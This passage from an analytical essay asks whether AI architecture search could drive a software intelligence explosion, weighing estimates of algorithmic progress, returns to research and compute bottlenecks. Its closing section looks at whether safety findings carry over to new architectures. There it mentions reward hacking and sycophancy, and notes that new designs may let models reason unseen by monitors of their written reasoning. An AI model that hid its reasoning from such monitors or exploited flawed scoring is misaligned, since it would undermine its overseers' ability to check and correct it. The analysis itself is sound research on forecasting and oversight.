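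Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b set how fast loss falls over time at fixed model size and data. One year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(a/α) and D by e^(b/β). Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the yearly compute-equivalent gain is the product of these factors, e^(a/α + b/β).

The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year. The 95% interval is about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year. Growth in compute contributed even more to the models' improvement over the period.

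This method does not identify any particular invention. The yearly factors include the effects of everything that changed apart from model size, the amount of data and post-training, so they combine architectures, optimisers and the quality of the training text. The researchers also tried formulas with different kinds of scaling exponents, including some that changed over time, and some of these formulas fitted almost as well. So these data cannot distinguish a steady stream of small inventions from one or two large ones whose gains grow with compute.

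Epoch AI reviewed this and similar estimates and found error bars ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. A common weakness is the assumption that all developers have equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the results in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than one such paper estimated. Developers also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Epoch's best guess is about 10-fold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

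An efficiency gain of 10-fold a year would be hard to explain by architecture. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. It is a mixture of experts with a different form of attention, but it is still recognisably a transformer. Part of the explanation may be that the transformer's gain grew with compute, and better data may be another part.

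Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for the importance of data. Developers once trained models on nearly raw web pages, but they now heavily filter and rewrite the text, generate some of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they care about. They also pay a lot for data. Surge AI, which supplies it, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. But the 3% figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and a developer cannot distil the world's strongest model from a stronger one. Some estimates that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data also still find very rapid progress, which is a problem for Millidge's view.

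Optimisers and other training methods matter too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes how Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. He kept the network the same size and cut the error rate by 60% by modernising the loss function, the optimiser and the methods for preventing overfitting.

### Crossing model recipes with datasets

The experiment mentioned in the first section crossed the model recipes of 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of the same years. It separates the effect of data from everything else more directly than a comparison of published results does, because the researchers trained the models themselves.

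The researchers took one recipe and one dataset for each of the seven years. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of these at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOPs and looked for the best model size at each budget. All models used the same tokenizer and context length.

The researchers compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a single fixed text would have favoured the dataset most similar to that text. They defined the gain as the compute an older recipe or dataset needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the newer one needed.

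| What changed | Gain per year | Gain from 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

(The last total comes from compounding the yearly figure over six years.)

The gain from data is 3.2 times the gain from recipes. The difference is smaller on a logarithmic scale, where data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain and recipes for the rest.

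The gains from changing the recipe and the dataset also overlap. If they multiplied, changing both would give a factor of 44, three times the measured gain. The two effects looked more independent in the benchmark scores themselves. A formula that added one fixed effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs, although the researchers had only one run of each combination.

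The recipe gain of 3.7 includes much more than architecture. Between GPT-2 and OLMo 2, developers made at least these changes:

| Type | Changes |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Rotary position embeddings, RMSNorm, SwiGLU, normalised queries and keys, normalisation at a different point in each layer |
| Other parts of training | Better optimisers, new learning-rate schedules, better starting weights, a penalty that discourages extreme outputs |

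The experiment did not measure these changes separately. Unless the changes in the second row were harmful overall, architecture's share of the gain is less than 3.7.

However, the newest recipe, OLMo 2, is not a mixture of experts, so the experiment left out one of the most important recent changes in architecture. The formula that Tian and colleagues fitted gives a mixture of experts a gain of about 3.6 at 10^19 FLOPs. Multiplying that by the recipe gain would give 13, slightly more than the gain from data. 13 is probably too high, since gains tend to overlap and Tian and colleagues measured loss instead of benchmark scores. But whether data or models rank higher depends on which recipe represents the state of the art.

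The ranking also depends on the test. The Pile, a dataset that includes medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers suspect that this material did little to help with questions written in ordinary web prose. The Pile might well have done better on a programming benchmark. Some newer datasets use a classifier to select text that should raise a model's performance, so they may be better suited to this kind of test.

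### How scale could change the ranking

All these models were tiny, and the researchers give reasons to expect a different balance in large ones. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large model can learn from much noisier text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large compute budget would have to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality.

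The gain from recipes, meanwhile, may grow with scale, because larger training runs can fail in new ways. The error signals that adjust the weights may explode or vanish, or the chips may run out of memory. Much research on models has gone into removing these obstacles. For example, normalising the queries and keys may do little for a small model but helps keep a large run stable.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports a similar pattern from experiments with small GPT-2-style models at two sizes. Changes that help at every scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The paper's examples include rotary position embeddings and layer normalisation, which are architectural, and FlashAttention, which is a faster program for computing the same attention. Changes that the paper classed as compute-dependent made the smaller models worse and left the larger ones roughly level with the baseline. That fits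 the idea that their benefits appear at larger scales, but the experiments did not show a clear gain from them at either size.

The paper's estimates for individual architectures are much larger. For the transformer, it compares the compute used for published translation results from 2017. The smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs, while the best earlier English–French model used 7.7 × 10^19, or 23 times as much. The larger transformer used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOPs, while a group of convolutional models with similar accuracy used 1.2 × 10^21, or 52 times as much. The second comparison probably overstates the transformer's advantage, because combining several models takes a lot of extra compute for a small gain in accuracy.

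The starting year matters a great deal because GPT-2 was already a transformer, so an experiment that starts in 2019 excludes the largest architectural gain of the period that *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers. Gundlach and colleagues started from the LSTM and attributed 72% of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, though they extrapolated a long way and did not measure data quality. The later period is probably the better guide to the pace of future progress, because a new search would start from a modern transformer.

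Comparisons between finished models combine the effects of architecture, data and the rest of training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that DeepSeek-V3 needed 2.8 million GPU-hours of training, while Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.8 million, 11 times as many, for similar or worse results. DeepSeek-V3 has a more efficient architecture, but it also used less precise arithmetic, different data and a different chip.

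Improving data by filtering has limits too. Most of the datasets in the crossing experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtering cannot add pages to it. The experiment did not test other ways of improving data, such as paying experts to write it or generating it with a model. An automated search can also look for better data. For example, an agent can test a new filter by training a small model on the text that passes it. This search would face the same difficulty as an architecture search, because the best filter for a small model may be too strict for a large one.

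### What people find when they can change everything else

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, running since 2024, to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The dataset stays the same, but contestants can change the architecture, the optimiser and the code, so the sequence of records gives some idea of how these compare.

The third record, an early breakthrough, came from a new optimiser called Muon. In one statistical analysis, the trend broke most sharply at the twelfth record, when contestants adopted FlexAttention, a tool that efficiently computes attention over selected parts of a text. This was partly a change of architecture and partly a faster way to run it. Contestants were still introducing new architectural ideas much later, such as Paired Head Attention in the fifty-eighth record. Architecture was therefore one of several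 sources of gains, and not the only one to produce a large jump.

The record leaves out failed attempts, so we can't tell from it whether architectural ideas succeed more or less often than other ideas. It also measures time on eight H100 chips, so a faster program counts as much as a model that learns more from each token.

The contest's code is public, and so are the papers behind many of the records, so an AI agent that speeds up the training may have remembered an improvement rather than worked one out.

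### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, the main training run in which a model learns to predict text, developers now use large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics problems. This can greatly improve a model without changing its architecture.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, whose capability index combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives o3 a slightly lower score of 147. The best score on that scale rose by only about 11 points from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. At that pace, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than a year and a half of progress.

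Reinforcement learning explains only part of that gap. Epoch AI points out that more reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning, and more compute for each answer all arrived within a few months of each other. Progress on three of its four measures was faster from about that time. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model only five attempts at a program and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning had not focused on tasks of that kind, which may be why progress on them did not speed up.

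The timing of faster progress at different companies also points towards reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with AI development. nostalgebraist suggests that it came from large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's had a year earlier, but neither explanation depends on a new architecture.

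Architecture and reinforcement learning are not entirely separate, though, since efficient designs such as Olmo Hybrid could make more reinforcement learning affordable.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. It measured all of them on the same unseen text from its own codebase. These figures are the best public evidence on pretraining at a leading company, and they show a sharp change.

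In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. At the later rate, the loss would fall by about 0.12 in nine months, more than it did in the previous three years. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

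Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, a larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. The loss began to fall steadily with GPT-5.3.

Some of the contrast could be an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord has questioned whether the shape of the curve is real. Mowshowitz thinks it probably is, but points out that GPT-4o split text into tokens differently from GPT-4 and that the figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, which could hide some progress in the earlier years and make the later fall look more sudden than it was.

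The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation for the fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026, close to the break in the curve, it had a new model, Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. OpenAI could then apply all the improvements made in the meantime and use a larger stock of chips. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but treats it as the default explanation unless another proves better.

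If gw is right, the recent rate of progress is not the new normal. The loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year over the four years since late 2022, which is about twice the rate of the flat period but only a third of the rate since February.

Anthropic's loss curve, published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), provides a partial check. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. In earlier years, Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A delay at OpenAI could therefore explain much of the contrast between the companies, but it would not explain an acceleration at Anthropic, if there really was one. The companies measured loss on different text, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

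Broader measures of ability did not speed up at the same time. Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in its trend in early 2026. According to Techkoll, METR offers a hypothesis for why in a research note of December 5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while most benchmarks let the model write many tokens before it answers. Models also differ in how well they use those extra tokens, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes. The balance between these two skills has varied over time among OpenAI's models. The hypothesis fits Kaplan's remark, also reported by Techkoll, that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in ability with almost no change in loss.

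A new architecture may have contributed to the fall. gentic.news, an AI news aggregator, reports that Spud, which it says is probably GPT-5.5, was "built on a new architecture and data mix". It does not describe the architecture or separate its effect from that of the data. A single unconfirmed line is also weak evidence. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-5.5's loss was similar to GPT-4.5's. The new model may have reached that loss with less compute, but by this measure it was not a large improvement on the best older models.

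The loss curve cannot show whether architecture matters more than data and the rest of training, because it gives one loss for each model but not the compute used to train it. More chips, better data, a better optimiser and a better architecture would each lower the loss. To isolate the effect of architecture, OpenAI would have to train the old and new designs on the same data with the same compute, and publish both results.

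## What does this mean for forecasts of self-improving AI?

The standard model of a software intelligence explosion treats all improvements to AI software as one quantity, so it doesn't separate architectures from other improvements. With the gains measured so far as inputs, the model predicts that architecture research on its own would slow down over time, even if AI did all of it. Architectures could still matter as one part of broader automation of AI research, or through a rare discovery on the scale of the transformer. Researchers disagree about how much of this could happen on a fixed stock of chips.

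### The feedback model

In their Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do all the research that people at AI companies do now, but the number of chips stayed constant. Better software lets those chips run more or better automated researchers, which then improve the software further. But improvements get harder to find, because researchers make the easy ones first.

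A single number, r, describes the balance between these two effects. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far:

software = constant × (cumulative research)^r

Doubling the software therefore requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). But software that is twice as good also does research twice as fast. Each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

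times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, they get longer.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r at 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year even though each doubling takes longer than the last. With r at 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and infinitely many of them would fit into less than three months. That is physically impossible, so r would have to fall as software approached the limits of the hardware, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

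Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* adds three inputs to the model: the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and the losses when many researchers work in parallel.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several published estimates, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

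| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly the compute needed to run language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Eth and Davidson's best guess is 1 to 4. They start from efficiency estimates like these and raise them by up to a factor of two for post-training, and perhaps by another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency estimates don't measure.

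None of these estimates includes a separate r for architecture. Eth and Davidson list architecture as one part of software, along with training algorithms, data, hyperparameters, prompting and the code that turns a model into an agent.

Tadepalli's model splits AI progress differently, into the share of research tasks AI can do and the work it does per unit of compute. The share has to keep growing, or the tasks that only people can do will hold up the rest. Efficiency has to grow too, or there will be less and less compute for each task on the same chips. Each has its own return to research, and progress accelerates only if both returns exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 random draws from plausible inputs, but Tadepalli warns that the inputs are too uncertain to treat this as the probability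 of an explosion. The return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

Efficiency here mainly means the compute needed to run a model, and reducing that compute is architecture search's clearest success with language models. NVIDIA's Puzzle, for example, made a model 2.17 times as fast. At Tadepalli's central rate of efficiency growth, about 2.5-fold a year, that equals roughly ten months of progress. It was a one-off gain, though, and the model lost a little accuracy.

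Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch AI's capability index instead. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return to research 1. They also estimate that a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if

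1 × x × 6.5 > 1

where x is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point. So x must be above about 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive after models had gained 16 points, which works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also expect the return per point to be rising, so progress could cross the threshold later.

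Their numbers allow a rough estimate of how much a small architectural gain would raise research productivity. Context-First DeltaNet, the design that AI agents found in October, produced a 10% gain. If that gain held in a leading model, it would add about 0.6 points to the index. At 9% per point, research productivity would rise by 5 or 6%.

### What if AI did the architecture research?

In the experiment that crossed model recipes with datasets, better recipes gave a gain of 1.24 a year. Suppose AI made research on recipes ten times as fast and improvements never got harder to find. Each year would then bring ten years' worth of gains:

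1.24^10 ≈ 8.6

That is a very fast rate, but improvements do get harder to find. People achieved the yearly 1.24 while the amount of research was growing quickly. Tadepalli puts the growth of research effort at leading companies at about 2.4-fold a year. If research on recipes grew at the same rate, its r would be

ln 1.24 / ln 2.4 ≈ 0.25

With growth that fast, all the research ever done would equal only about 1.2 years of work at today's pace. One year at ten times today's pace would multiply the total by 9.6, for a gain of 9.6^0.25, or about 1.8x. A second year at that tenfold pace would bring a gain of only 1.17x, less than people achieve now.

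With r at 0.25, the feedback loop would not sustain rapid gains, because each doubling would take 2^3, or eight, times as long as the one before. If the first took a month, the second would take eight months and the third more than five years.

This estimate of r is very rough. The recipes include new optimisers as well as architectures, which inflates r for architecture alone, but the experiment also used small models and left out mixture of experts, which lowers it. Multiplying in the roughly 3.6-fold gain from mixture of experts at that scale would raise r to about 0.5, and each doubling would still take twice as long as the last. For r to reach 1, architectures alone would have to improve efficiency 2.4-fold every year.

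### Can more researchers make up for limited compute?

Automated researchers also need compute for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and research labour L in a standard economic formula:

effective research = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets how much compute matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise effective research only up to a ceiling. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if it would also do so with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

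The estimates of σ come from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used more of it per employee. Using raw compute gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour replaces compute easily. But the companies' largest models also grew. If a useful experiment has to be close in size to the largest model, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. Using the number of such experiments instead of raw compute gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

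We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Their estimates of σ would be the same with any other constant fraction, but would change if the fraction varied over time.

The difference matters a lot for the earlier example. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, and AI provides ten times as much labour while research compute stays fixed.

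| How well labour replaces compute | Speed-up of research | Yearly gain if nothing gets harder | First-year gain with r at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is never a limit | 10 | 8.6 | 1.8 |
| Easily (σ = 2.58) | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Partly (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1 | 1.24 | 1.17 |

The bottom right figure is lower than today's 1.24 because research effort has stopped growing.

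Many past inventions needed little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including new architectures, optimisers and ways of spreading training over many chips. About half would have been possible even if developers had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs on a single machine. A large training run today uses 2.5 million times as much compute.

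Barnett counts only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each innovation, which leaves out failed ideas and most later tests at larger scale. The compute used to develop new innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOPs by 2028, about 1% of the compute in a large training run today.

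Finding out whether a new architecture works at full size can take much more compute than inventing it. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

### Gains that depend on training compute

A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of the final model. If much past progress came from applying more compute to a few inventions, such as the transformer, the usual estimates of r overstate researchers' contribution. Epoch AI argues that existing models of an intelligence explosion ignore this.

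Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is optimistic about most obstacles but accepts the point. If software progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, r would be half as large, which could "very plausibly" prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.95.

Epoch AI also gives a reason to raise r. Many estimates assume that software efficiency improves about threefold a year, but Epoch AI's best guess is now tenfold. Since ln 10 is about 2.1 times ln 3, that change would roughly double r and cancel out the halving. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, still came to think an explosion was less likely, but did not rule it out.

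Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the limit with an extreme case, in which capability depends on algorithms A and training compute T as

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become.

They also reply that researchers may have found inventions that work best at large scale because compute was expected to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have a reason to look for inventions that help at the scale they had, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible but hard to test, because the main advances in language models all came while training compute was growing rapidly.

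### Ways around the limits

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to get more out of a fixed experiment budget. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Automated researchers could find bugs before a run starts, choose more informative experiments and stop a run as soon as its result was clear. They could also extrapolate from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

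In Whitfill and Wu's model, researchers who can learn as much from a run with a thousandth of the compute can do a thousand times as many experiments. This one-off gain does not change whether progress accelerates unless AI keeps getting better at extrapolating from small runs. More efficient software does not help either, because it raises the effective size of the largest AI model as much as it raises the effective research budget.

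Extrapolation is also harder in architecture search than in the GPT-4 example, where OpenAI was predicting the results of a single design. Architecture search requires predicting which of many designs will be best, and their ranking can change with scale.

Another reply is that research could shift towards work that needs less compute, such as fine-tuning, prompting and data. Forethought argues that AI could write demonstrations, design training tasks and check how well they worked. Improving data is easier while human experts can still supply something better, but once AI surpasses them, it will have to create better data from scratch, which takes more thought and compute. Forethought expects this to slow every later step by about the same proportion, so each step could still be faster than the one before. It would be surprised if problems with data more than doubled the length of an intelligence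 explosion.

This reply makes rapid self-improvement more plausible but architecture less important to it. Epoch AI also thinks better training tasks alone could drive an explosion.

New architectures have a disadvantage that Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's AI was trained on millions of human-written articles, tutorials and programs about the transformer. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and AI still needs many more examples than a person does to understand something new. AI that matches human researchers at working on transformers could therefore fall behind them when working on an architecture it invented. A company would have to generate a large body of examples or avoid the new design. The agents that have designed architectures so far relied heavily on published ideas, which fits this concern.

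Training time is a further obstacle. A company can use a better prompt the same day, but a new architecture usually requires training a model from scratch, which can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms could shorten training. However, a company that uses a twofold efficiency gain to halve training time cannot also use that gain to train a more capable model.

### How well do agents do open-ended research?

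AI agents are now good at research tasks with a clear score, but the evidence on open-ended work is mixed. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars of compute. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and METR published them in July, before the latest models were released.

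Agents are also improving at choosing what to do next. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions in AI research. The 2025 models did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had low success rates on complex debugging problems.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of AI development much more than others. It should help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less with architectures, where checking takes many. Such uneven help would produce a short burst of growth. For example, suppose two processes each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute use falls to 55% of what it was, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if the improved process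 used no compute, the gain would be only twofold.

Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, also sees AI's ability to check its own work as the main gap. Yang said in an interview that people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*). If an AI cannot tell a good change from a bad one, the loop may stop after one round.

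### Current forecasts

Forecasts vary widely, partly because they concern different events. Cunningham and colleagues report the views of Anthropic's Jack Clark and a panel that METR surveyed. Schlak interviewed Jeff Clune, a computer scientist whose company, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR's panel | August 2025 | A tripling of the growth rate of effective compute by 2029: 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
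| Anson Ho | February 2026 | Software progress of five orders of magnitude in a year if AI automates AI research: about 15% |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028: 60% |
| Jeff Clune | July 2026 | Self-improving AI: about 10% within two years, 50% within five |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028: 35–65% |
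| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029: about 20% |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In a debate on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

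None of these events requires a new architecture. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is that AI already seems to be speeding up research in general at one company. Tadepalli notes that the project's 2025 model, like Eth and Davidson's, measured research as one quantity, so a better architecture would count only as more software progress. The successor system Clark describes could have the same architecture as the system that built it. In Clune's more open-ended approach, AI experiments on its own code.

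Forethought makes the stronger assumption that AI pushing well beyond today's research would invent techniques as important as mixture of experts, and probably some as important as the transformer. In its account, AI makes these inventions after it has matched human researchers, so they result from automated research before they contribute to further progress.

### Three claims about architecture search

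The evidence is against architecture search alone driving a takeoff. With an r of roughly 0.25 to 0.5, architectures would get harder to improve faster than AI could speed up the work. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, also distinguish architecture search from recursive self-improvement. They put architecture search among methods that let AI change its own structure or code. They reserve "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can change everything, including its training data, and that designs a series of more capable successors. At the end of 2025, they still described recursive self-improvement as theoretical.

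**Architecture search could add to a broader automation of research.** This is much more plausible. If gains from architecture, data and other sources multiply, their values of r add up. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, and subtracting 0.25 to 0.5 for architecture would leave about 0.6 to 0.8. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below, so a modest contribution from any source, including architecture, could decide which happens. The calculation is only illustrative, because gains overlap in practice and Tadepalli's figure mainly measures the compute needed to run a model.

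**A rare new architecture could bring a jump, and a larger one if AI already did all the research.** While people still do most of the research, a tenfold gain would equal about one year of software progress at Epoch AI's best guess, or two years at the older estimate of threefold a year. Once AI does all the research, the same discovery would also make research ten times as fast.

The feedback model can show how much that might add. Suppose r is 0.7, so that progress is slowing, and software is doubling every month when the discovery arrives. After the initial tenfold gain, software would improve about another 200-fold in three months before progress fell back to its earlier pace. Without the discovery, it would improve about 4.5-fold in the same three months. A single invention could therefore cause a large burst of progress even if r stayed below 1.

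That calculation generously assumes that the new design makes models ten times cheaper to run as well as to train, that a company can start using it at once, and that experiments never limit progress. Over the past decade, only the transformer seems to have brought a gain that large. Mixture of experts comes closest, with a gain of about 7x in a larger test. In both cases, the gain appears to have grown with training compute. The best-tested design from AI agents has a gain of about 1.1x.

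## Do safety findings carry over to new architectures?

Most research on how language models work internally has used transformers. If a search found a successor to the transformer, developers would need to know which of those findings still applied. The few tests so far suggest that tools for reading and changing a model's internal activity usually work on state-space models and hybrids, once researchers recalibrate the tools. Findings about particular parts of a transformer carry over less well. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is the safety method most at risk, because some new architectures let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

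### What a finding depends on

Some safety findings concern behaviour that a model learns from its data and training. For example, rewarding answers that people like will probably encourage sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in any model that learns from rewards. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, requires only a flawed score and a model able to find the flaw. We should expect such findings to hold across architectures, unless the architectures differ in a relevant ability. For example, a model with a fixed-size memory might lose a safety instruction from the start of a long text, even if its training taught it to obey such instructions.

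Other findings concern how a model represents information. In transformers, for example, a single direction in the model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a harmful request. This could result from the transformer architecture, or it could be something any model would learn from similar text. Finding out which requires experiments.

The remaining findings depend on a particular component. Researchers have traced some abilities to individual attention heads, which a pure state-space model doesn't have. Findings about written reasoning are also in this group, because transformers need to write down their steps partly due to the way their layers are connected.

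### Why similar scaling says little about internals

Transformers, recent linear-attention models and hybrids improve with scale at similar rates, but this does not show that they work the same way internally. Several theories hold that the data largely determines the scaling exponent. If so, models with quite different mechanisms would have the same exponent as long as they learned the same patterns.

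Even two networks with identical outputs can store information differently. Suppose that one network represents a token as a list of numbers h. Another stores Rh, where R is a rotation, and its later weights undo the rotation. Their losses are the same at every scale. Now suppose researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from a network's internal activity, on the first network. The probe computes w·h. On the second network it would compute w·Rh, which is generally meaningless. It works again only if researchers rotate the probe as well:

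(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h

Chae (2026), in *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures*, found another broad similarity between architectures, but it doesn't show whether their mechanisms are the same. Chae measured how quickly small disturbances to a model's internal activity fade as they pass through one block of layers. If the block scales a disturbance in some direction by a factor |ζ|, the decay rate is λ = −ln|ζ|. For slow decay, the density of directions with rate λ was proportional to λ^β. The exponent β was about −0.17 in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and about −0.1 in a transformer with 410 million. In both models, slowly fading directions were slightly more common than they would be if decay rates were evenly spread.

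Chae points out that this resemblance does not make the underlying computations equivalent. In Mamba, the memory update alone had different decay rates from the whole block, so the resemblance to a transformer appeared only when all the parts acted together. The comparison also covers only one model of each kind, and the transformer measurements used passages of at most 28 tokens.

### Steering and probing recurrent models

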